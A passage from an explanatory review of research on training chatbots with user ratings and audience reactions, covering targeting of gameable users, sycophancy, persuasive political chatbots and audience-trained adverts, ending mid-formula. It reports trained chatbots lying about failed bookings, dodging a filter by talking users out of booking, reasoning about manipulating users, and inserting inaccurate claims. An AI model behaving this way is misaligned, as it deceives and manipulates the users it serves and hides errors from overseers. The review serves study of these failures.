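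The chatbot learned to target gameable users even when their profiles did not mention gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the profiles differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to target the gameable users even faster. In another version, both kinds of user began with identical profiles and messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with the others, so its mistakes also harmed people who would never have rewarded harmful answers.

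These experiments show that the behaviour can arise from ordinary training on ratings, but not how often it would. No real users took part, the booking tool always failed, and the models were small by current standards. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters if even a small minority of real users would rate answers this way. Two per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 would have been 10 million people, although OpenAI's accounts contain no evidence that GPT-4o targeted particular users.

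### How an average hides a small group

Suppose 200 of a chatbot's 10,000 users are gameable, and the chatbot gives harmful answers to 2 per cent of these users and 2 per cent of the rest. After training on users' ratings, it gives harmful answers to 70 per cent of the gameable users and 0.5 per cent of the rest.

| Group | Harmed before | Harmed after |
|---|---|---|
| 200 gameable users | 4 | 140 |
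| 9,800 other users | 196 | 49 |
| All 10,000 users | 200 (2.0%) | 189 (1.9%) |

The overall rate of harmful answers falls slightly, even though gameable users are now 35 times as likely to receive one. A test using prompts without personal details might show an even larger improvement, because the chatbot would probably treat those prompts like prompts from the majority.

Williams and colleagues found much the same on public benchmarks. They used one test of toxic language and two of sycophancy, which check whether a model changes its answers or feedback to suit the user's stated view. Many of the trained models scored about the same as the original, even when every user in training was gameable. When 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained models scored no differently from the original.

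Reporting results separately for each group would expose the problem, but a developer has to know which groups to compare, and would not think to sort users by a trait such as favourite colour. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations like those used in training, because these contain whatever cues the model has learned to use. Outside auditors usually can't do this, because they don't have the training conversations.

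### Safeguards that helped and safeguards that backfired

Developers often mix safety examples into later training so that a model keeps its earlier good behaviour. Williams and colleagues tried this with two public datasets. Even when such examples made up three-quarters of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. But they improved the models' benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would have underestimated the problem.

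Filtering the training data worked better. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to check each conversation and remove harmful ones, however highly users had rated them. For this check, they tried a simple question about harm, a list of written principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was best in every case, and combining the more successful ones gave no clear further improvement.

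In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings. Instead, the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they wanted to travel in such bad weather. The filter let this through, although it had access to the failed booking and its instructions described hiding errors as deception. The new behaviour is arguably worse for the user, who would soon discover a missing ticket but may never learn why the chatbot advised against the trip.

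In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the seriously harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed. This was probably because the remaining examples were still selected by user rating, which favoured the permitted answers closest to the harmful ones.

Reading a model's reasoning may not solve this either. When Williams and colleagues let a trained chatbot reason privately before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even though it had not been trained with written reasoning. Some of the reasoning openly considered manipulating the user for the user's own benefit, which a monitor could catch. But written reasoning does not always reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so the researchers draw no firm conclusion about intent.

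### What sycophantic answers do to people

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on people who asked a chatbot about a conflict with someone else. The journal version (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third, bringing the total to 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where members of an online forum had judged the person to be in the wrong, then read one reply. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds of live chat. In each experiment, the chatbot either endorsed the participant's actions or disapproved of them.

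The table gives the difference that endorsement made, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying its stated source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received disapproving replies, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received endorsing replies. Neither the reply's tone (warm or neutral) nor its stated source (a person or an AI) significantly affected participants' judgements of the conflict.

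People nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality, and in the live chat they were 13 per cent more willing to return to the chatbot for similar questions. These results support OpenAI's explanation by showing that ratings can favour more harmful answers, but they don't establish that this happened in GPT-4o's training.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from disapproving replies making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left it out because people often took neutral replies as approval. The researchers also measured intentions shortly after a single conversation, and people may not act on them.

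*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include a group that received no AI advice, and the results are more reassuring. The study's 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot offered 63 per cent more arguments for the person's leaning than against it, but its advice still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 per cent had expected the advice to move those choices further apart.

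The chatbot probably made choices less polarised by supplying useful information along with its agreement, since accuracy on questions with a right answer rose by 0.12 standard deviations. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, this moderating effect shrank, but choices were still not significantly more polarised than without AI. A chatbot given only one side of a quarrel has less independent information to offer, which may be why the results for personal conflicts look worse.

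Two smaller pieces of evidence come from tasks where people have to find something out. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule, and a popular chatbot's default answers made them more confident without bringing them closer to finding it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a less sycophantic chatbot corrected more of novices' wrong beliefs than a more sycophantic one.

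Warning users about sycophancy might help. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated ideally rational users who became more and more certain of something false as a chatbot kept agreeing with them. This happened much less often when the users suspected sycophancy, though it still happened. Real people may discount a chatbot's agreement less consistently than the simulated users did.

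### How sycophantic current models are

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. When a forum's community had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time on average. Anthropic and OpenAI responded to the study by pointing to their recent work on reducing sycophancy, according to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated, Scientists Warn*.

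In May 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages, two for each decision in their experiment, to 54 other models from eight companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the chatbot in the experiment, and newer models were not clearly more sycophantic than older ones. The comparison covers only first replies to fairly impersonal decisions, so it provides little evidence about long conversations or people in distress.

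Their participants rated the extra-sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, whose participants compared endorsement with disapproval, because people may prefer some validation to none and still dislike too much. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of sycophancy users like best. If so, ratings would discourage gross flattery but would also discourage developers from reducing sycophancy below that level, even where that would serve users better.

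### What user ratings record that tests miss

Users' reactions helped reveal the problem with GPT-4o within two days, after offline evaluations had missed it. They also reveal needs that a developer has not thought to test. OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work. A thumbs-down is useful too, because it usually means something went wrong, even if it doesn't show what.

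Written complaints can show what went wrong. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT and found users who no longer trusted its praise because it would validate any position. About 1.3 per cent of the discussions raised this problem. Other users valued the validation, and some treated the chatbot as an accessible form of therapy. Simply training a model to be less agreeable could take away support these users need.

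A developer can learn from user feedback without using it directly as a reward, for example by using bad ratings to choose which conversations experts review. Experts would still miss harmful answers that users liked, so they would also need to review a sample of highly rated conversations.

Asking users for ratings later, as OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction implies, would catch some of the harm that immediate ratings miss. For example, a traveller who finds that there is no booking will give a lower rating. But someone who never apologised to a friend because a chatbot said they were in the right may still be satisfied with the advice months later.

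## Political chatbots selected for changing opinions

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked people for their opinions before and after a conversation with a chatbot, and used the difference as a feedback signal. This signal measures whether the conversation changed someone's mind, while a thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer. The researchers also checked the chatbots' factual claims, which played no part in the signal, so their results show what happened to accuracy when they selected for persuasion.

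### Choosing the reply most likely to change a mind

The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and several universities, ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. They used 19 language models and 707 statements about British politics. In all, 42,357 people took part. The researchers report 76,977 participants because they counted people once for each experiment they joined.

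Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 and explained their view. They then discussed the statement for two to ten turns with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular side, and rated their agreement again. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A chatbot's persuasive effect is the difference, in points, between its users' average final rating and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

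The researchers trained a reward model by fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. It predicted how much a person's opinion would change, based on the conversation so far. In the second experiment, the chatbot wrote 12 candidate replies at every turn (20 in the third), and the system sent the one with the highest predicted change. For example, if a participant objected that a bus lane would slow her drive to work, the reward model would score 12 answers to that objection, and the system would send the one predicted to change her opinion most.

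This is best-of-n selection applied at each turn, and its effects add up over the conversation. Choosing one of 12 candidates moves the text at most 1.57 nats from what the chatbot would otherwise have written. Over seven turns the limit is about 11 nats, the same as for choosing one text from about 160,000.

The researchers measured how much new participants actually changed their opinions, so they could tell whether selection by the reward model worked. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they did not vary the number of candidates within an experiment, so their results cannot show at what point further selection would stop helping.

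### Selection compared with prompts, personal data and size

The reward model increased persuasion most in open models. It raised the persuasive effect of two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 and 405 billion parameters, by 2.32 points from a baseline of 7.3. For models that their developers had already trained extensively, such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, the average gain was only 0.63 points from a baseline of 9.8. These models gained nothing in the second experiment and 0.80 points in the third.

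The researchers suggest that developers' training makes a model's replies more alike, so the reward model has less variation to select from. This is consistent with the statistics of picking the best of several candidates. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 12 candidates is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above. Halving the spread of scores halves this gain, and increasing the candidates from 12 to 20 recovers little of the loss.

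The table compares the reward model with the other methods. The first row compares two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size but were trained differently after the initial stage.

| Method | Change in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 |
| Reward model, open models | +2.32 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence instead of a basic prompt | +2.29 |
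| Ten times the computing power in initial training | +1.59 |
| Reward model, developers' models | +0.63 |
| Personalisation | +0.43 |
| Fine-tuning open models on successful conversations | +0.26 (not significant) |

According to the study's abstract, training after the initial stage increased persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent, and prompting by as much as 27 per cent. The 51 per cent matches the reward model's effect on the smaller Llama, whose persuasive effect rose from 5.93 to 8.97 points. This made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The reward model's gains were much smaller on average, at about 32 per cent for the two Llama models together and 6 per cent for the developers' models. The 27 per cent compares the prompt to use facts and evidence (10.60 points) with a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible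 (8.34 points).

Fine-tuning the Llama models on 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations produced no measurable gain, possibly because a large change of opinion depends as much on the participant as on the chatbot. A mediocre conversation with someone who was easy to persuade could end up in the training set, and the model would learn to imitate it. The reward model instead compared possible replies to the same person at the same point in a conversation.

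Personalisation had a small effect, adding no more than one point by any method the researchers tried. In the first experiment, they gave the chatbot the participant's initial rating and explanation. Later they trained models and reward models on data that also included details such as age, gender and party. The results are somewhat reassuring about microtargeting, the tailoring of political messages to personal data. But every chatbot could also learn about the participant from the conversation, so the experiments measured only what the extra data added.

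The effect of model size on persuasion depends on which models one compares. Among open models with the same conversational training, persuasive effects ranged from 1.2 points for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 8.7 points for the largest Llama. The abstract's statement that size had a smaller effect is therefore true of the next tenfold increase in computing power, but not of the whole range. Among the developers' models, the researchers found no reliable relation between size and persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, both of which probably used much more computing power.

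The 3.50-point gap between the two versions of GPT-4o is also larger than the 3.19 points that the researchers predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power. OpenAI released the March version four weeks before the sycophantic update of April 2025, but outsiders do not know what OpenAI changed, so the study cannot show whether training on users' preferences made that version more persuasive.

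### The number of factual claims

The researchers tested a basic prompt and seven prompts that described a strategy. They used GPT-4o to count the checkable factual claims in every conversation. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers. The table shows the results of the third experiment, which used only developers' models.

| Prompt | Claims per conversation | Effect relative to the basic prompt (points) |
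|---|---|---|
| Information: present facts and evidence | 21.8 | +2.81 |
| Debate: use techniques from parliamentary debates | 12.8 | +1.16 |
| Free choice among all the strategies | 12.4 | +1.87 |
| Norms: show that other people agree | 12.0 | −0.91 |
| Storytelling | 6.9 | −0.80 |
| Basic: be as persuasive as possible | 4.3 | 0 |
| Deep canvassing: listen first, then argue | 2.4 | −3.47 |
| Moral reframing: appeal to the person's values | 2.1 | −1.82 |

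Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the number of claims, which they call information density, is a key source of AI's persuasive power. Across all three experiments, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of opinion change. Differences in information density explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effects between conditions, and 75 per cent among developers' models.

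The number of claims cannot fully explain the differences in persuasion. The norms prompt produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic prompt but persuaded people slightly less, so what the claims are about probably matters too. Choosing replies with the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation for the Llama models. At 0.30 points each, these would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. The rest must have come from something else about the chosen replies, such as which facts they used or how well they answered the participant.

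One reassuring result is that facts and evidence worked better than any of the psychological strategies, even though optimising for belief change could have favoured emotional pressure or appeals to group identity. The researchers caution that the psychological strategies might work better for human persuaders, for example because people may see an AI as less empathic. The reward model could also only select among replies that the chatbot had written under a given prompt, which left little opportunity for new forms of pressure to emerge.

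### The cost in accuracy

The researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of each of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. Overall, 81 per cent did. The ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, but the fact-checkers rated only 198 messages, all from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It is therefore less certain how well the automatic checker judged the newer models, some of which had the lowest accuracy scores.

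Several methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate:

- The reward model reduced the share of accurate claims from the Llama models by 2.22 percentage points.
- When told to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62 per cent of its claims, compared with 78 per cent under the other prompts.
- The same instruction reduced GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70 to 56 per cent in the second experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in the third.
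- The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made 12.53 points fewer accurate claims than the August 2024 version.

The number of inaccurate claims per conversation rose more steeply than these percentages, because the model also made more claims overall. With the information prompt, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which nine or ten would have been inaccurate. With the other prompts it made fewer than ten, of which about two would have been inaccurate. The information prompt also gave the user about twice as many accurate claims, but the user had to work out which claims were accurate.

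The abstract describes the loss of accuracy as systematic, which is a little too strong. In the third experiment, the reward model made the developers' models 0.80 points more persuasive, while the share of accurate claims fell by 0.30 points, which was not statistically significant. Larger open models were both more persuasive and more accurate than smaller ones. Fine-tuning on successful conversations increased the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points and left persuasiveness about the same, so developers can improve accuracy without making models less persuasive.

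### Whether false claims are what persuades people

Hackenburg and colleagues found more support for the idea that false claims are a by-product of these persuasive conversations than for the idea that they cause the persuasion. A chatbot that has to produce 20 facts might run out of ones it can state reliably. Under the other explanation, false claims persuade people because an invented statistic can be more striking than a real one.

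In one condition, the researchers told the larger Llama to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.51 points higher than with the ordinary information prompt, and its persuasiveness was 0.73 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The test is fairly weak because the instruction changed the model's accuracy so little, and it cannot show how persuasive a much more dishonest chatbot would be. Across all three experiments, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive after the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

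Scoring replies by how much they change beliefs does not filter out false claims, even if those claims add nothing to persuasion, and it does not distinguish evidence from pressure. A developer could try removing replies with false claims before the reward model chooses among the rest. If false claims are only a by-product, this should reduce persuasiveness very little as long as enough replies remain, but the researchers did not test it.

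### The most persuasive configuration and its effect a month later

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how much someone could change opinions by combining the best model, prompt, training and personalisation. They fitted a statistical model to predict the effect of each combination, then looked at the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. Each prediction came from data on other conversations, so selecting the highest ones should not have inflated the result.

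These conversations changed opinions by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 points across all conditions. Among people who had initially disagreed with the chatbot's position, the effect was 26.1 points. The chatbot made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30.0 per cent (about seven) were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0 per cent (about one) on average.

These figures come from the manuscript prepared for Science. In the July 2025 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues reported an effect of 26.5 points on people who had initially disagreed, 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7 per cent of claims inaccurate. The manuscript still gives the effect on people who disagreed as 74.3 per cent above average, which is correct for the preprint's 26.5 points but slightly too high for the manuscript's 26.1. The other main results, including the effects of the reward model, the prompts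 and personalisation, are the same in both versions.

One month after the first experiment, the researchers remeasured the opinions of people who had talked to GPT-4o. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained. In the part of the experiment that also tested a 200-word written message, the effect of a conversation fell from 8.8 to 3.2 points and that of the message from 6.1 to 3.0, so the conversation's advantage almost disappeared. The follow-up did not include any chatbot that used the reward model, so it is unknown whether the extra persuasion gained through selection lasts.

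### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

The researchers had suggested that language models might out-persuade even elite human persuaders, because the models can produce large amounts of information almost instantly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. They used several AI models, including the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and did not apply a reward model. Feedback from the earlier experiments still shaped these chatbots, because the researchers gave them the information prompt, which had been the most persuasive.

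Three of the four experiments concerned opinions on ten British policy questions. Participants chatted by text with a person or an AI, without being told which. The control group discussed a neutral topic with an AI. The AI persuaders changed opinions by about 13 points on average, more than any group of people did.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 132 | None | 4.7 |
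| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | The tournament itself | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 further hours with an AI tool | 9.7 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy questions themselves and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but none outperformed the average AI by a statistically significant margin.

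The coaching gave debaters feedback similar to what the reward model had learned from. They could see how much each of their past conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and what the AI would have said at any point. They then wrote longer messages and made 54 per cent more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. One reason may be that they added only 1.6 claims per conversation, going from about three to between four and five, while the AI made about 37.

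### What happened at human speed and length

An AI message averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, whereas a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore limited the AI to about the same length and speed in some conversations. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6.

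The limits reduced the number of claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Consistent with this explanation, participants rated the limited AI 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but only 6 to 7 points lower for how much they enjoyed the conversation and felt understood. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) explained 89 per cent of the differences in persuasive effect.

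This is strong evidence that the AI's advantage depended on how much it could write, but weaker evidence that the number of claims caused it. The researchers reduced length and speed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. A slower conversation may give people more time to think of objections. The limited AI still made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. When the researchers compared people and AI at the same number of claims, people did slightly better, by 1.4 points, although the difference could be due to chance.

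The experiments also support the earlier finding that false claims persuade about as well as true ones. The number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent of the differences between groups, less than the total number of claims did. Participants mostly failed to notice inaccuracy, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders.

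### Donations to charity

The fourth experiment measured donations, because a change in a rating may not lead to action. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action than at changing their opinions. They therefore used a different prompt, instructing Claude Opus 4.6 to explain what an individual donation to Save the Children achieves. The model competed against 18 canvassers from a company that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

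After the conversation, each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but this ratio is imprecise because the confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated gave more.

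The experiment shows that AI persuasion can affect what people do with real money, at least when the sums are small. It does not show that the chatbot scoring highest for changing opinions would also raise the most money, because the researchers chose the donation prompt using separate evidence about behaviour. When they offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no remaining effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

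### What paid survey conversations cannot show

Both studies paid people who had signed up for online surveys to take part. Participants in the first study could leave after two turns and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average, which suggests that many found the conversation interesting. This does not show that people would start a political conversation with a chatbot, or read hundreds of words from it, without being paid. Hackenburg and colleagues add that for mass persuasion, the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

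The ranking of methods probably generalises better than the sizes of their effects. Earlier research found that experiments with paid online participants and experiments with nationally representative samples tend to agree on which messages work best. Outside a survey, prompting a chatbot to use information may therefore still persuade people more than prompting it to tell stories, even if both effects are much smaller.

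Each participant also heard from only one side. During an election campaign, they might also talk to friends, read the news and hear from a rival party's chatbot. The experiments cannot show how far these influences would cancel each other out, or whether a chatbot would mislead people more than the political messages it replaced. All the human persuaders were strangers to the participants and could communicate only by text, without pasting in prepared answers. A doctor, a friend or a canvasser on the doorstep might be more persuasive.

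Some participants may have changed their ratings because they guessed what the researchers wanted. A follow-up in September 2026 makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people for their opinions again 5 to 10 months after the conversations and received 2,782 responses. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points but was still detectable. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points and was no longer detectable. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points.

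A two-point effect could still matter in a close election if it reached enough voters, but it is much smaller than the immediate effect. Regular chatbot users might discuss the same issue many times, and the researchers did not test whether repeated conversations would make the effect last longer or grow.

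## Adverts, campaign messages and posts trained on audience reactions

An advert, a campaign statement or a news post has to appeal to many people, whereas a political chatbot can adapt its arguments to one person. These texts usually compete with others, so the obvious feedback signal is which text the audience picks. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models on this signal and found that invented figures, populist slogans and other harmful content mostly became more common as the texts became more popular.

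### Training on the winner of each pair

Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both open models with 8 billion parameters, wrote sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from the biographies of US congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

The model wrote two versions from each source text, reasoning in writing before each one. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 audience members, who each commented on both versions and chose one without seeing the source text.

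The first training method, rejection fine-tuning, teaches the model to reproduce the version that most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning that preceded it, and discards the other version. It minimises

L_RFT = −E[ log π(m_w | a) ],

where a is the source text, m_w is the winning version, π(m_w | a) is the probability that the model writes it, and E is the average over the training examples.

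The second method, text feedback, also teaches the model to predict what the audience members wrote about the two versions:

L_TFB = L_RFT − λ · E[ Σ log π(t_i | a, m_1, m_2) ].

Here t_i is audience member i's comment, the sum runs over all 20 members, and λ is the weight of the comments. El and Zou set λ to 1. Unlike a vote on a whole text, a comment can identify the part that persuaded someone.

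This is mild optimisation. A model that reproduced the winners exactly would be equivalent to best-of-2 selection, whose KL divergence from the original model is at most ln 2 − 1/2, or 0.19 nats, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16. It would beat the original model at most two-thirds of the time, because its output would be the better of two independent drafts, and the original model's single draft has a one-in-three chance of being the best of the three. Fine-tuning does not reproduce the winners exactly, so the trained models may have moved further from the original.

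### What the headline percentages measure

In their abstract, El and Zou report a 6.3 per cent increase in sales, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share and a 7.5 per cent boost in engagement. These are excess win rates, the share of choices that a trained model won against its untrained version, minus 50 per cent. The sales figure comes from Llama's pitches, which won 56.3 per cent of the choices. Total sales could not rise, because every simulated customer had to buy exactly one product. Qwen's pitches barely improved, winning 50.1 or 50.5 per cent depending on the training method, but its posts won 55.4 or 57.5 per cent.

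GPT-4o then checked the test texts for five kinds of harmful content. The table shows the percentage of texts in which it found each kind.

| Content | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, winners | Qwen, winners and comments | Llama, untrained | Llama, winners | Llama, winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in pitches | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
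| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

The most striking figure in the abstract, a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation, refers to a rise from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of Qwen's posts, or from about 17 to 49 posts in 1,024. The same method reduced Llama's rate from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent, which was still higher than Qwen's.

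The abstract's figures for sales and elections combine results from different training runs, while its social media figures all describe the same model. The 6.3 per cent gain in sales comes from Llama trained only on the winning texts, but the 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing reported with it comes from Llama trained on comments as well. In the election results, the gain in votes comes from Llama, but the increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen.

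El and Zou report that harmful content increased in 9 of 10 cases, where a case is one model and one measure. Their count matches the table, where the only exception is disinformation in Llama's posts. If the two training methods are counted separately, harmful content increased in 18 of 20 results.

Some of these increases are too small to be reliable. El and Zou ran the judge three times and averaged the results. The 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing comes entirely from one run, in which the judge flagged about 18 pitches from the untrained model and 28 from the trained one. In the other two runs, the rate was 2.54 per cent both before and after training. El and Zou also report a strong correlation between success and harm in 8 of 10 cases, but each correlation is calculated from at most three points, one for the untrained model and one for each of its two trained versions.

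### How much the harmful content helped

The invented details probably account for little of the texts' success. The share of Qwen's posts with disinformation rose by 3.1 percentage points. If each of these extra posts was certain to win a comparison that it would otherwise have had an even chance of winning, that would explain about 1.6 points of the 7.5-point gain in win rate. For Llama's pitches, the same calculation explains 0.2 points of a 5.9-point gain. The rest must have come from other changes in the writing or from false claims that the judge missed.

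If the false claims are only a by-product, as they seemed to be in Hackenburg and colleagues' political chatbots, it would be easier to appeal to audiences without them than the paper's title suggests.

Most of El and Zou's examples are small embellishments. One article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people, but a Qwen or Llama model trained with audience comments wrote a post that put the number at 80. A pitch for a watch case praised its soft silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. The simulated audience could not check such details, so the models were not penalised for inventing them. El and Zou suggest that real users might recognise and reject some fabrications.

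Every prompt included an instruction to stay true to the source. For posts, the instruction was to get as many likes as possible "while staying faithful to the facts". El and Zou kept this instruction in the prompt during training, but selected training examples only by the audience's choice. When the audience chose an embellished post, the model learned to write similar posts despite the instruction to be accurate. El and Zou did not train a model without the instruction, so it may still have prevented some false claims.

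### The judge, a second audience and a test with people

The questions put to the judge were narrower than the names of the measures suggest. A text counted as disinformation if it contained any number that was not in the source. This rule catches true figures from outside the source and misses false claims that contain no number. A text counted as populist if it used charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken", though El and Zou accept that such phrases can reflect genuine public sentiment. For sales pitches, the judge was asked whether the text recommended or played down unfair or deceptive practices, and the question did not mention the product description.

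El and Zou checked 20 of the judge's verdicts on each measure by hand. They agreed with 18 of the 20 on each of four measures and with 16 on unsafe encouragement. Twenty verdicts per measure give only a rough estimate of the judge's error rate, which matters when the judge finds the harmful content in only 1 or 2 per cent of texts.

Most of the evidence for harm comes from an unusual audience of 20 members, whose short biographies were based on film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou therefore repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained texts again won more often, but harmful content increased in only 13 of 20 results. Populism and misrepresentation rose in every case with both audiences. With the second audience, disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average,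 and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7 per cent.

The untrained models' rates also differed between the two sets of experiments, although their prompts did not depend on the audience. Untrained Llama put disinformation in 7.78 per cent of its posts in one set and 5.86 per cent in the other. This gap is probably due to chance, but it is almost as large as the fall that followed training. The best-supported results are the rise in populist language and the rise in disinformation in Qwen's posts after training with comments, because both appeared with both audiences and were large relative to the judge's inconsistency.

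El and Zou also asked people to choose between pitches for 49 products, one from the untrained Llama and one from Llama trained with comments. The 38 people who passed the attention checks chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), close to the 55.9 per cent in the simulation. El and Zou tested significance as if the 925 choices were independent, but they came from the same 38 people and 49 pairs of pitches, so the result is less certain than the test implies.

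This is useful evidence that simulated customers can predict what people prefer, at least for sales pitches. It provides little evidence about harm, because at a rate of 2.6 per cent, only about one of the 49 trained pitches would have contained a misrepresentation.

### An advertising model that Meta trained on clicks

Meta has already used audience reactions to train a model for real adverts. The model, AdLlama, suggests new versions of an advertiser's text (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*). The advertiser can use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and can run up to five versions of an advert.

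The researchers, all current or former Meta employees, started with adverts for which people had written several texts to go with the same picture and target audience. They formed about 7 million pairs of texts and labelled the one with the higher click-through rate (the share of views that led to a click) as better. A reward model trained on these pairs picked the text with the higher rate in about 57 per cent of new pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

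They used PPO to train a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters to maximise

reward score − β · KL divergence − α · length,

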